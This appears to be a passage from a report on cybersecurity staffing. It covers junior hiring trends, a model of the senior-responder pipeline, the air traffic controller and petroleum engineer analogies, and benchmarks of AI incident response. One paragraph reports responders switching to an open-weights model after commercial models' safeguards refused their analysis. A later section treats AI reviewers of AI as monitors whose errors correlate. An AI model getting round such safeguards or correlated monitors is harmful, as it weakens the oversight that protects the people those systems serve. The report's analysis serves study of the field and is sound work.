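Security analysts rank 43rd on the study's list of the fifty largest occupations in the most exposed fifth, but the study reports no separate result for them. Its case studies include software developers, customer service staff and computer occupations as a group. Leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the overall estimate, so the finding does not depend on security jobs, which could have done better or worse than average. ADP sorts workers into more than 7,000 standard job titles, so a separate series for security analysts looks feasible if enough of them are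 young.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. It compares junior employment at firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI into the business with junior employment at other firms. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment fell sharply at the adopting firms relative to the rest, according to a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). The paper mainly compares junior and senior workers across whole firms, so it does not show what happened to security analysts.

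That date is surprisingly early, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and few firms could have reorganised junior work around it so quickly. Some of the difference may come from the firms themselves, for instance if early adopters of AI had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that firms choose whether to adopt AI, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the reasons for adopting it.

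Other research is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors, but also Danish and American studies that found no clear effect on overall employment. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) describes an analysis of job postings in 110 economies. It found that postings in AI-exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but that junior postings did not fall significantly more than senior ones. If that is right, AI may be reducing hiring at every level of those occupations rather than mainly for juniors.

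### Separating AI from other causes

The strong 2025 baseline accounts for most of the 26.4% headline figure, but not for the decline since 2023, when postings in defence and response were about a third higher than they are now. The 2023 level may itself have been partly inflated, since employers in many office occupations hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. By that measure, a little under half of the fall reversed a temporary boom, and the rest took the exposed occupations below their 2018 and 2019 level. Frank and colleagues similarly reported, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), that the trouble in these jobs began before generative AI.

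The timing in security also suggests an earlier cause. Saurabh cited a decline in job advertisements for security analysts between 2022 and 2024. AI agents that could triage alerts with little help were rare then, so such agents can hardly explain most of the decline.

Tighter budgets are another possible explanation. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and employers who expect a lean year can stop recruiting more easily than they can dismiss people. Deidre Diamond, chief executive of CyberSN, told Zorz that executive turnover and reconsidered budgets had put security leadership posts on hold. The same freeze would probably affect junior posts. In the payroll study, however, adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates made almost no difference, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. This is fairly good evidence that borrowing costs are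 not the main cause across the economy, but security budgets could still have tightened for other reasons.

Education has a larger effect on the estimate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from about 18 to 9 percentage points. Something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data don't show which explanation is right, so AI's true contribution could be well below the headline estimate.

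Offshoring and remote work are harder to rule out as causes in security than elsewhere. When an American company closes its night shift and buys monitoring from a provider in another country, those jobs disappear from CyberSN's count, even if the provider hires juniors to do the work. The payroll study found the same pattern for young people in jobs that cannot be done remotely, which is evidence against offshoring as the explanation across the whole economy. But those jobs include bank tellers and receptionists, whereas a SOC analyst can watch a network from almost anywhere. If much junior work has moved abroad, the American cohort is shrinking but the worldwide one may not be. An American employer looking for a senior responder in 2032 could then recruit abroad, at least for work that doesn't require someone on site or a security clearance.

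Employers also preferred experienced people long before they had AI. ISC2's 2024 survey found many teams with no entry-level staff. Job Bank's *Job prospects Cybersecurity Analyst in Ontario*, a Canadian government guide, notes that employers tend to look for specialised experience. The Canadian Cybersecurity Network suggests that small teams want people who can contribute immediately, but says its count cannot show whether this, automation or something else lowered the junior share. A long-standing preference explains why junior posts are scarce, but not why they are becoming scarcer, unless the preference has strengthened. Canadian employers in general do not seem to be turning against beginners. In a survey by the staffing company ManpowerGroup, reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *Entry-level, overall hiring outlook show improvement in Canada*, 40% said they were considering junior candidates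 more and 20% said they were pulling back. Whatever is holding back juniors in Canadian security may therefore be specific to the field.

The best evidence that AI is contributing to the decline comes from differences between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use the AI model Claude to separate jobs where it mostly does the task from jobs where it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. Rising interest rates or the aftermath of the pandemic would not obviously produce that difference. Alert triage belongs mostly in the first group, so SOC analysts should be among the more affected workers, although the study did not test them.

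The evidence suggests that the end of the pandemic boom and tighter budgets were the main causes of the earlier decline in security hiring, and that AI became a more important cause from about 2025.

### The size of the missing cohort

A reasonable guess is that American employers now hire between a tenth and a quarter fewer juniors into security operations than they did in 2023. Security postings overall fell by 14% over that period, defence and response postings fell by about 24%, and the payroll shortfall for young people in exposed jobs is 19%. These figures measure different things, so their rough agreement may be partly coincidence. The guess assumes that the entry-level share of defence postings stayed about the same. If employers now ask for more experience in the same jobs, as the AI Workforce Consortium believes, the fall in junior hiring is larger.

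The payroll figure might overstate the national gap. In the American Community Survey, a government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 percentage points by 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The two figures are much closer for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and many security teams work in those industries. There is little evidence from outside the United States. Junior-titled postings in the G7 grew slightly, and eleven advertisements in Canada are too few to establish a trend.

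The cohort of junior hires has probably shrunk only modestly. A company that used to hire ten junior analysts a year might now hire eight or nine. That is a much milder drop than headlines about AI eliminating entry-level jobs imply, but it could add up if it lasts for several years or deepens as AI triage spreads.

Senior staff have been only partly spared. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the most exposed occupations, much as it did for that age group elsewhere. In cybersecurity, however, Barracuda's respondents reported cuts equally at junior and senior levels, and SANS found incident responders among the roles employers were cutting. Coker reports that American postings fell 38.9% for chief information security officers and 41% for cybersecurity leads between 2025 and 2026. Much of that fall reversed a strong year, since management postings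 are only about 8% below their 2023 level, compared with 24% for defence postings.

Employers seem to favour experience, but they are also choosing between specialities. Postings for security architects rose 14% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while those for security analysts fell 11%. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled in a year, to about 2,400. Over the same period, postings for penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find their weaknesses, fell by nearly half, although the work usually takes years to learn.

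## How long before fewer juniors means fewer seniors?

A cut in junior hiring cannot reduce the number of senior responders until the missing recruits would have become seniors. The number then falls slowly because most existing seniors keep working. With plausible inputs, permanently halving junior hiring would reduce a country's number of seniors by 8% to 20% within ten years. Over the same period, a small rise in the share of seniors who quit could add almost as much to a shortage, and growing demand could add far more.

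### A stock-and-flow model

A stock-and-flow model tracks the size of a group by subtracting the people who leave each year and adding the people who join. For senior responders:

S(t) = (1 − d) × S(t − 1) + p × J(t − F)

- S(t) is the number of senior responders at the end of year t.
- d is the exit rate, the share of seniors who leave senior security work in a year.
- F is the formation time in years.
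- J(t − F) is the number of juniors whom employers hired F years earlier.
- p is the share of those juniors who reach senior level.

Suppose a country has 10,000 seniors and 6% of them leave each year. To keep that number steady, it needs 600 new seniors a year, which it gets if employers hire 1,000 juniors a year and 60% of them become seniors. All numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Now suppose that from year 1, employers hire only 500 juniors a year. If juniors take seven years to become seniors, the number of seniors does not change before year 8, when 600 leave and only 300 replace them, so 9,700 remain. By year 10, about 9,150 remain.

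The working estimate, with a formation time of six years and an exit rate of 6%, gives about 8,900 seniors in year 10. With a formation time of five years and an exit rate of 10%, the decline starts in year 6 and about 7,950 seniors remain in year 10. The two changes contribute about equally to the difference, since either alone would leave roughly 8,650. Faster training makes the shortage worse because a shorter pipeline empties sooner, though it also refills sooner once hiring recovers.

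In both cases the number of seniors slowly settles at 5,000, half the starting level. The remaining gap halves about every eleven years at 6% exits and about every seven years at 10%. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, uses the same equation for experienced workers across the economy who judge whether other people's work is correct. With exits of 3.3% a year, half of the eventual decline takes about 21 years after the first missing cohort should have matured. Gan also calculates that the decline in junior work between 2022 and 2025 would fully reach senior ranks in 2031 with a six-year lag, or in 2040 with a fifteen-year lag. Gan considers these dates fairly robust because they follow from counting cohorts, but considers the size of the decline much less certain.

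Halving is a deliberately large cut. Evidence on American hiring suggests a fall of 10% to 25%. That would leave 9,600 to 9,800 seniors in year 10 under the slower assumptions and 9,000 to 9,600 under the faster ones. The 2% to 4% loss in the slower case would be hard for a country to notice if it doesn't count these workers carefully.

### Exits and demand

The exit rate affects the number of seniors immediately, whereas junior hiring affects it only years later. If exits rise from 6% to 7% and hiring doesn't change, about 9,250 seniors remain in year 10, nearly as few as if employers had halved junior hiring. If employers halve junior hiring but retain enough seniors to cut exits to 5%, about 9,950 remain. Burnout or early retirement could therefore produce a shortage by 2028, the date in Gartner's forecast.

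The exit rate in the model is lower than the turnover that managers see. Crowley found that SOC staff most commonly stay three to five years, which implies that a fifth to a third leave their employer each year. Many of them presumably take another security job, and those who were seniors still count as seniors. The model also leaves out people who enter senior work from system administration or software engineering. If, starting in year 8, 100 of them a year replaced some of the missing juniors, about 9,450 seniors would remain in year 10 after the halving.

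Growth in demand can matter more than any of this. If the need for seniors grows by 5% a year, employers will want about 16,300 in year 10. With halved hiring and the slower assumptions, they will have 9,150, about 7,150 too few. They would have been 6,300 short even without the cut in junior hiring, so the cut accounts for only about an eighth of the gap, or a quarter under the faster assumptions. To keep pace with 5% growth, a country that loses 6% of its seniors a year needs 1,100 new ones in the first year, compared with 600 if demand were flat, and employers would have had to hire almost twice as many juniors seven years earlier.

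Gan gives a reason why demand might rise before supply falls. When a machine produces work at low cost, there is more to check, but the number of people who can check it is fixed in the short run. Suppose software can check a fifth of the output and people have time for half of the rest, so that together they check 60%. If the volume doubles and software still checks a fifth, people can check only another fifth, and the total falls to 40%. Demand could also fall if AI takes over enough of the judgement as well as the routine work. A decline of 2% a year would leave employers needing about 8,150 seniors in year 10, fewer than they would have even after halving junior hiring.

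### A hiring freeze and a permanent cut

In this scenario, employers hire no juniors in years 1 and 2 and then return to normal. With a seven-year formation time and 6% exits, the number of seniors falls sharply to about 8,850 in year 9 and then starts to recover. For the first few years of the shortage, the freeze leaves fewer seniors than a permanent halving of junior hiring would. From year 11 the permanent halving leaves fewer, and the difference keeps growing.

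| Year | Halved hiring (7-year formation, 6% exits) | Halved hiring (5-year formation, 10% exits) | Two-year freeze (7-year formation, 6% exits) | Seniors needed if demand grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,750 |
| 10 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 8,900 | 16,300 |
| 15 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 9,200 | 20,800 |
| 20 | 7,250 | 6,050 | 9,400 | 26,550 |

Employers could make up for a freeze by hiring twice the usual number of juniors in years 3 and 4, which would bring the number of seniors back above 10,000 by year 11. But they would have to start about five years before anyone noticed a shortage. If they waited until year 8, when the shortage first appeared, the extra recruits would not become seniors until year 15.

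Whether employers have frozen junior hiring temporarily or cut it permanently depends on why they stopped. Tight budgets usually ease, but a company that has automated alert triage has little reason to start hiring triage analysts again. Remote work is another possible cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it is too early to blame AI for the fall in early-career hiring, because the occupations most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home. Managers do not expect a quick recovery. In the survey behind *Will AI Replace Juniors*, which covered 1,435 German firms, they expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners.

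The supply of seniors can also fall while junior hiring holds steady, if juniors take longer to learn. If becoming a senior took nine years instead of seven, the loss of seniors would be about the same as from a two-year hiring freeze. The loss would start earlier, because the change would delay people already partway through their training.

### Why employers do not hire ahead

Invented numbers can illustrate Ross's argument that each employer has a reason to leave training to others. A company hires ten juniors, each of whom costs $100,000 more during training than their work is worth. Six become seniors, and each senior is worth $300,000 more than their pay to whoever employs them. Employers as a whole spend $1 million and gain $1.8 million. But if four of the six have moved elsewhere by the time they become seniors, the company gains only $600,000 and loses $400,000 overall. It does better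 to hire no juniors and recruit one of its competitors' seniors.

The trainees benefit too, so in principle they could pay for their own training. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains why they seldom can. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully put it into words. Nobody can prove to a court whether an employer passed it on, and a lender cannot repossess it if the trainee fails to repay. Beginners with no savings therefore do routine tasks for modest wages in exchange for working next to people they can learn from.

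In a SOC, much of that routine work was alert triage. An AI that triages alerts makes a beginner's work less valuable, so taking on a junior costs the employer more than it used to, even if the training hasn't changed.

Companies may not invest in juniors even when their own people are more useful to them than outsiders. The food wholesaler, for example, would surely prefer a responder who already knew its warehouse systems. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this advantage in a model of how firms hire and promote. Firms in the model promote only from within, yet they hire no more juniors than they need for current work, because the future value of one more senior is less than the wage they would have to pay a junior now.

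### Learning from weaker mentors

Ide's main result is that automation can slow the transfer of expertise without reducing the number of junior jobs. In the model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next. An expert needs several routine tasks done, some by machines and the rest by novices, and each novice acquires the skill of the expert they work for. The least skilled experts cannot afford to hire anyone, while the best each train more than one successor, so average skill rises from one generation to the next.

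When machines take over more of the routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The novices whom the best experts no longer need go to work for less skilled experts who previously could not afford to hire. Output rises immediately because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are now working. But some novices now learn from weaker mentors and become weaker mentors themselves, so skill grows more slowly from then on.

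In Ide's illustrative example, automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output jumps by about 68%, but skill growth falls from about 30% per period to about 10%. After three periods, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation. The discount rate in the example suggests that each period is about ten years, so this would take about thirty years.

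The equivalent in security would be a specialist response firm that handles major intrusions every month and now hires one graduate a year instead of two, because AI collects the evidence. The other graduate joins a manufacturer's SOC, where the most experienced person has led the response to only one serious incident. Employment statistics would show two junior security jobs both before and after the change.

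Ide also describes conditions in which technology has the opposite effect. If machines save experts enough supervision time, the experts can run more projects at once and train more novices in total, even though each project needs fewer. A senior responder who no longer has to correct written summaries might lead three investigations in the time two used to take, with a junior on each. Technology that creates new work for novices also speeds up learning. But experts will train fewer people if machines are only slightly better than novices, or if supervising the remaining novices takes up most of their time. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits this case better, because firms that adopt it have cut junior hiring relative to other firms.

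No one has yet shown that AI is moving juniors towards weaker mentors, and the evidence Ide cites comes from other settings. Economists who finished their doctorates when universities were doing little hiring started at lower-ranked institutions and produced less research for years afterwards. Young engineers at one large company received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. These findings make it plausible that the choice of mentor matters in security too. But the model probably overstates how much, because it assumes that a novice learns from one expert and copies that expert's skill exactly, whereas security analysts change employers often and can study published accounts of intrusions at other organisations.

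### Hiring freezes that repeat

Friebel and colleagues model what happens when companies adjust their hiring as the number of seniors changes. A company in their model has a fixed amount of work. Its seniors do as much of it as they can, and the company hires just enough juniors to finish the rest. Some juniors become seniors in the next period, and some people at both levels leave.

In one of their simulations, a company begins with about 41 seniors and 43 juniors. AI then makes each senior about 70% more productive but barely helps juniors. The existing seniors can now do almost all the work, so the company needs fewer than one junior. By the next period, 17 seniors have left and almost nobody has trained to replace them, so the company has 24 seniors and must hire 40 juniors. Many of those juniors become seniors, and in the following period the company needs only 26 juniors. The swings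 gradually shrink until there are about 29 seniors and 30 juniors. In the simulation, 41% of seniors leave each period, so if real exit rates are between 6% and 10% a year, a period represents roughly five to eight years. The hiring freeze and the rehiring after it would then take more than a decade.

Venables forecasts that security departments will change from a pyramid to a diamond. In this model, the long-run number of juniors per senior depends only on how fast juniors learn and how often juniors and seniors leave. If AI only makes seniors more productive, the diamond will be temporary. A lasting diamond requires juniors to learn faster or people to stay longer. If AI does speed up learning, a company can safely employ fewer juniors, because a larger share of them become seniors.

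The size of the swings depends on assumptions that fit security imperfectly. Companies in the model consider only the current period's work, and the amount of work never changes. When Friebel and colleagues let cheaper work attract more customers, the cycle can start with a hiring boom and end in a freeze. The number of juniors in the model also rises as soon as there is a shortage, whereas a security company that wants 40 beginners may need a year or two to find and train them. Still, the model illustrates the danger of judging the future supply of seniors by how many there are now, because its company has the most seniors relative to its needs just when it stops training new ones.

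### Learning only what AI cannot do

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) instead models a fall and then a recovery in junior jobs. AI first reduces the need for juniors by taking over documented, routine work, and the number of junior jobs reaches its lowest point in 2027. AI then gradually learns to do more of the work that required experience, and a junior using AI can do that work for about a third of a senior's cost. Juniors rise from 58% of the firm's staff to 66% by 2035, or 75% if the firm's own seniors pass on their judgement to its AI.

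Most of these juniors never become seniors, however. Catrinescu assumes that people become experts only by doing work that the AI does not cover, and that work shrinks as the AI improves. Unless a firm deliberately gives beginners difficult cases and makes them answerable for the results, it stops producing its own seniors. In the main scenario, the firm begins to run short of seniors in 2032. It leaves 1.5% of all tasks undone by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to do work that the AI does not cover falls much further, by 41% by 2035 and 79% by 2050.

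If Catrinescu is right, a SOC could look well staffed for years and then be unable to handle an unfamiliar kind of intrusion. But the model's dates deserve little weight for security. Catrinescu calibrates the model to experiments on other kinds of office work and assumes a speed of AI adoption. Much of the result also depends on how fast AI acquires experts' tacit knowledge, for which Catrinescu has no measurement.

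The assumption that AI needs a continuing supply of human practice to learn from is also doubtful. Catrinescu's evidence for it is the collapse of Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers whose posts helped train early language models. Users asked more than 200,000 new questions a month in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. But AI models became much better at programming during that decline, so they must have been learning from other sources too.

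### Air traffic controllers after 1981

About 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike on 3 August 1981. Two days later President Reagan dismissed the more than 11,000 who had not returned to work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost nearly two-thirds of its controllers, most of them fully trained. Because the dismissals removed experienced people rather than beginners, the shortage began immediately. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly an occupation can rebuild its senior ranks than of how long a cut in junior hiring takes to have an effect.

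The FAA expected to restore staffing in about two years, although training a controller normally took about three. Restoring staffing took closer to ten. In the meantime, supervisors, military controllers and people who had not joined the strike kept the system running, and the FAA limited flights at 22 of the busiest airports. It recruited heavily, but about four in ten newcomers failed the initial screening at its academy. Rehiring the dismissed controllers would have been the quickest remedy, but the government did not allow it until 1993.

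The dismissals caused a second problem about 25 years later, when most of the replacements, who had joined within a few years of one another, became eligible to retire at about the same time. This time the forecasts were good. Congress's audit office warned of the wave in 2002, and in 2004 the FAA projected that 73% of its controllers would become eligible to retire within ten years. It planned to hire about 12,500 replacements. Controllers left somewhat faster than projected, and trainees rose from about 15% of the workforce in 2004 to 25% in 2008, so total staffing figures did not show the loss of fully qualified controllers.

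Hiring only partly offset that wave of retirements. Budget cuts stopped recruitment for much of 2013, and the pandemic closed the academy for several months in 2020. By 2023 the FAA was still about 3,000 controllers short of its target. It could not keep the supply of qualified controllers steady even though it had advantages that security employers lack. It knew every controller's age, controllers had to retire at 56, and few other employers could poach the people it trained.

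### Petroleum engineers after the 1980s oil price collapse

Petroleum engineering is closer to the forecast for security, because the occupation lost its beginners. Oil prices weakened in the early 1980s and then fell from about $30 a barrel in November 1985 to about $12 in July 1986. Oil companies laid off staff and almost stopped recruiting graduates. The United States had about 11,000 petroleum engineering undergraduates in 1983, and that number fell by more than four-fifths over the following decade.

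Experienced engineers take about ten years to develop, so a shortage might have appeared in the mid-1990s, but oil stayed cheap for most of that decade and companies needed few engineers. By around 2000 the industry was warning of a "great crew change", in which about half of its technical staff would retire within roughly ten years, with too few mid-career people to replace them. The shortage became serious from about 2004, nearly twenty years after the collapse, as rising oil prices led companies to drill more. Median pay for petroleum engineers in the United States rose from about $88,500 in 2004 to about $130,000 in 2012.

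The forecasters were right about the missing generation, but retirements were more gradual than they had expected. Many older engineers stayed on or came back as consultants. Higher pay drew students into the subject, and by about 2014 undergraduate enrolment was back to its 1983 level. Graduates could fill junior posts within a few years, but they could not replace people with fifteen years' experience.

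Falling demand ended the shortage before the new graduates could become senior. The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and companies laid off engineers again. Students who had chosen the subject during the boom graduated during the layoffs, and enrolment collapsed for the second time.

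## Will defenders still need as many senior people?

Whether there is a shortage of senior responders depends on demand as well as supply. The juniors whom employers did not hire in 2025 will be missing from the senior ranks from about 2031. If AI can do most senior work by then, few employers will need them. This is the best argument against the forecast of a shortage, because it holds even if junior hiring never recovers.

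AI's ability to attack networks has improved fast enough to make the argument plausible. Lin, Jones and colleagues tested AI agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines, and their own agent placed second overall (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2026). Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive capabilities far more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). In an earlier study by their organisation, RAND, AI gave participants no statistically significant help.

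*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest version of the argument, claiming that expertise which once took years of apprenticeship now costs almost nothing to copy and that people will become supervisors of AI. Several of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops the AI agent they describe. In hacking contests, that agent finished a set of forensics problems in about seven minutes, while people took more than four and a half days. But on the hardest problems, the agent took about one and a half times as long as people did. Contest problems also have known answers, whereas a responder often doesn't know whether there is anything left to find.

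### How well AI handles intrusions

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one realistic test of senior work. The researchers attacked ten cloud servers, copied the disks, and gave the copies to 23 AI models along with the alerts from a security product. Only 30% to 40% of the actions in the attacks had triggered alerts. Each model had to reconstruct the intrusion and write a plan for repairing the damage.

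The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs. No model fully detected and fixed the problems on any server. The models followed up alerts well but rarely searched the rest of the disk. Their plans often stopped at the obvious fix, such as deleting a malicious file, without replacing stolen passwords or checking that the business's service still worked. The models averaged 58.8% at detecting hidden mechanisms that let an intruder return, like the scheduled task that the food wholesaler's threat hunter found on the sixth day.

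The test covers one machine at a time, and the models wrote reports instead of acting. Three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, graded the reports. Wang and colleagues compared the models with an automated scanner but not with people, so it is unclear how far a senior responder would have beaten them. The scores are also rising, with planning improving from 56.4% to 58.0% to 65.7% across three successive versions of Claude Opus.

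AI can also make some containment decisions under pressure. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) ran seven kinds of attack on two live practice networks that included industrial equipment. When an intruder used a stolen administrator password, a defence with fixed rules lost all five of the files it was protecting within six minutes, while an AI isolated the finance computer before the first theft. In another attack, a noisy intruder distracted the fixed-rule defence while a quiet one stole the files. A combination of rules and AI protected every file in all three trials. These decisions are close to the one the wholesaler's senior responder had to make at three in the morning.

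That success depended on human-designed software that condensed the logs into a short list of warning signs. When Boboila and colleagues gave a small, older model the raw logs, 313 of its 469 actions would have isolated the defenders' own machine. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the wrong machine in all 20 of its attempts. The system also leaves resetting the main administrator password to people, because programs across a network may depend on that password, nobody can reliably list them all, and the defenders may need the account to recover. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defence, whereas a skilled human intruder might.

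AI systems also struggled to judge when not to act in other tests. *OpenSec* (2026) put four models through 40 test incidents each. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 83% of incidents, depending on the model. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, found that models from 2025 often mistook harmless activity for attacks. On one set of logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80% of the harmless sections. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), five people experienced in log analysis were better than the automated agents at ignoring false alerts, although the sample was tiny and the agents were not language models.

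The worst scores come from threat hunting. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave models between 75,000 and 135,000 log records and no hints, and the best model correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a larger run with 11 models, in which no model found more than half of the events in every category of attack technique. This result is less bad than it sounds, because each hunt allowed 50 database queries and counted every malicious event, whereas a human hunter needs only enough of them to expose the intruder. Simbian, the company behind the test, sells a security operations platform, so it benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate on their own.

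Narrower tests give much higher scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 31 questions from a public investigation contest, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. It also earned 50.0% without access to the logs, so it had probably seen some of the answers in training. Claude Fable 5's scores are better evidence of skill, because it earned 14.6% without the logs and 88.4% with them. AI therefore seems able to investigate well when somebody asks it the right question. Deciding what to ask is a large part of the work of hunters and senior responders, and the models did worst at that.

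All these scores probably understate what AI can do now. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) collected security test results for 71 models and found that many of the models had become obsolete since the tests came out. Researchers have also rarely studied senior tasks. Of the studies reviewed in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), about 1% covered threat hunting and 3% covered forensics.

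### More output from each senior

AI could reduce demand for senior responders long before it can replace them, by letting each one do more. Suppose a senior responder spends 60% of the week gathering evidence and writing reports, and AI halves that time. Seven senior responders could then do the work of ten, which would offset about seven years of 5% annual growth in demand.

Some evidence suggests that experienced people gain the most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, experienced teams became much more productive, while less skilled ones had weaker results. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, AI helped most on problems of medium difficulty, and senior people kept an advantage on the hardest. Help Net Security's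 *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that in a separate 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but the best human team still solved more than the best AI team. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the strongest may simply have been more eager to try it.

Demand will fall only if employers also use the time AI saves to reduce staffing. Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks, which sells SOC automation, said in CRN's *Why Cybersecurity Jobs Are Likely To Resist AI Layoff Pressures* that customers never ask for a tool to replace half their people, but want the people they have to do more. Fink has a reason to reassure the analysts who help choose such tools, but many teams have a backlog of uninvestigated alerts that could absorb the time saved. Some employers have nevertheless cut experienced staff and attributed the cuts to AI.

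Small teams cannot easily manage with fewer seniors, however productive each one becomes. A company that uses a rota of four to keep one senior on call day and night cannot drop to three without tiring them or leaving gaps. It can employ fewer only by sharing seniors with other companies.

### Expertise at vendors and outsourced providers

Sharing responders between companies could greatly reduce demand. Suppose 200 companies each have a serious intrusion once every two years, and each intrusion occupies one senior responder for two weeks. If each company kept its own responder, there would be 200 of them, but on average only about four would be needed at any moment. If the intrusions are unrelated, a shared provider with nine responders would have enough more than 99% of the time.

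This assumes that the intrusions are unrelated. If one attack hits 20 of the 200 companies in the same week, the provider can help fewer than half of them. In July 2021, criminals spread ransomware through a flaw in Kaseya's remote-management software, which many outsourced IT providers used to look after their customers' computers. Kaseya estimated that the ransomware reached 800 to 1,500 businesses through fewer than 60 of its direct customers. An attacker who gains control of a security provider could likewise hit hundreds of companies, and could also stop the provider from helping them.

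It also assumes that an outsider can do the job equally well. Pete Shoard of Gartner expects expertise to move to vendors and outsourced providers. But he wrote in Nation Thailand that people have an advantage over machines partly because they know the organisation and its office dynamics, and he advised security managers to make a business case for keeping an in-house team. A provider's responder would need time to learn that the wholesaler's lorries load at five, though AI might shorten that time by keeping an up-to-date description of each customer's systems.

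Relying on a few AI developers concentrates risk in a similar way. According to preliminary accounts collected in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used AI agents in mid-2026 to reconstruct more than 17,000 events from an intrusion. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked some of their analysis, so they switched to GLM 5.2, a model whose weights are public. Claude Opus 4.7 likewise refused every attempt at one of the ten servers in the test by Wang and colleagues. Developers can relax such safeguards for verified responders. But if many victims depend on the same model, a refusal or an outage could slow them all at once, and each would suddenly need more human responders.

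### AI that checks other AI

AI systems could also take over the checking that Kessel and others expect to keep people employed. Suppose one AI wrongly dismisses 10 of every 100 real attacks, and a second AI checks its dismissals. If the second AI also misses a tenth of attacks, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only one attack goes undetected. If it misses half of the attacks that the first one missed, five go undetected.

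Research on AI judges suggests that different models are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from one provider, so buying the reviewer from another company may not help much. In up to 28% of its comparisons between two AI systems, treating each judge's vote as independent made one system look significantly better, while a test that allowed for shared mistakes did not. Using a different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models were wrong in the same places.

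None of these studies tested security alerts, and the overlap in a SOC could be larger or smaller. Human reviewers also share blind spots, especially if they learned from the same playbook. But an attacker who finds an activity that a widely used model classifies as harmless can repeat it against every organisation that relies on that model. A reviewer with similar blind spots would offer little protection.

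Reviewers are more useful when they have different evidence. XBOW, an AI system that looks for flaws in websites, tests some suspected flaws by running the attack in a real browser. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), these checks are good at removing false alarms but cannot settle unfamiliar cases, and XBOW's human team reviewed its reports before submitting them. Incident response offers fewer such tests, and no equivalent test can confirm that an intruder has gone.

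### Why demand could rise

Much of the progress that makes defenders more productive also helps attackers. If novices can now carry out attacks that used to require experts, organisations that were never worth an expert attacker's time become targets. Many of them have no security staff. Chris Ebley of the technology firm Blackwood told CRN that AI will give such institutions the equivalent of an analyst for the first time. Those AI analysts will presumably detect intrusions that would previously have gone unnoticed, and someone will have to lead the response to them.

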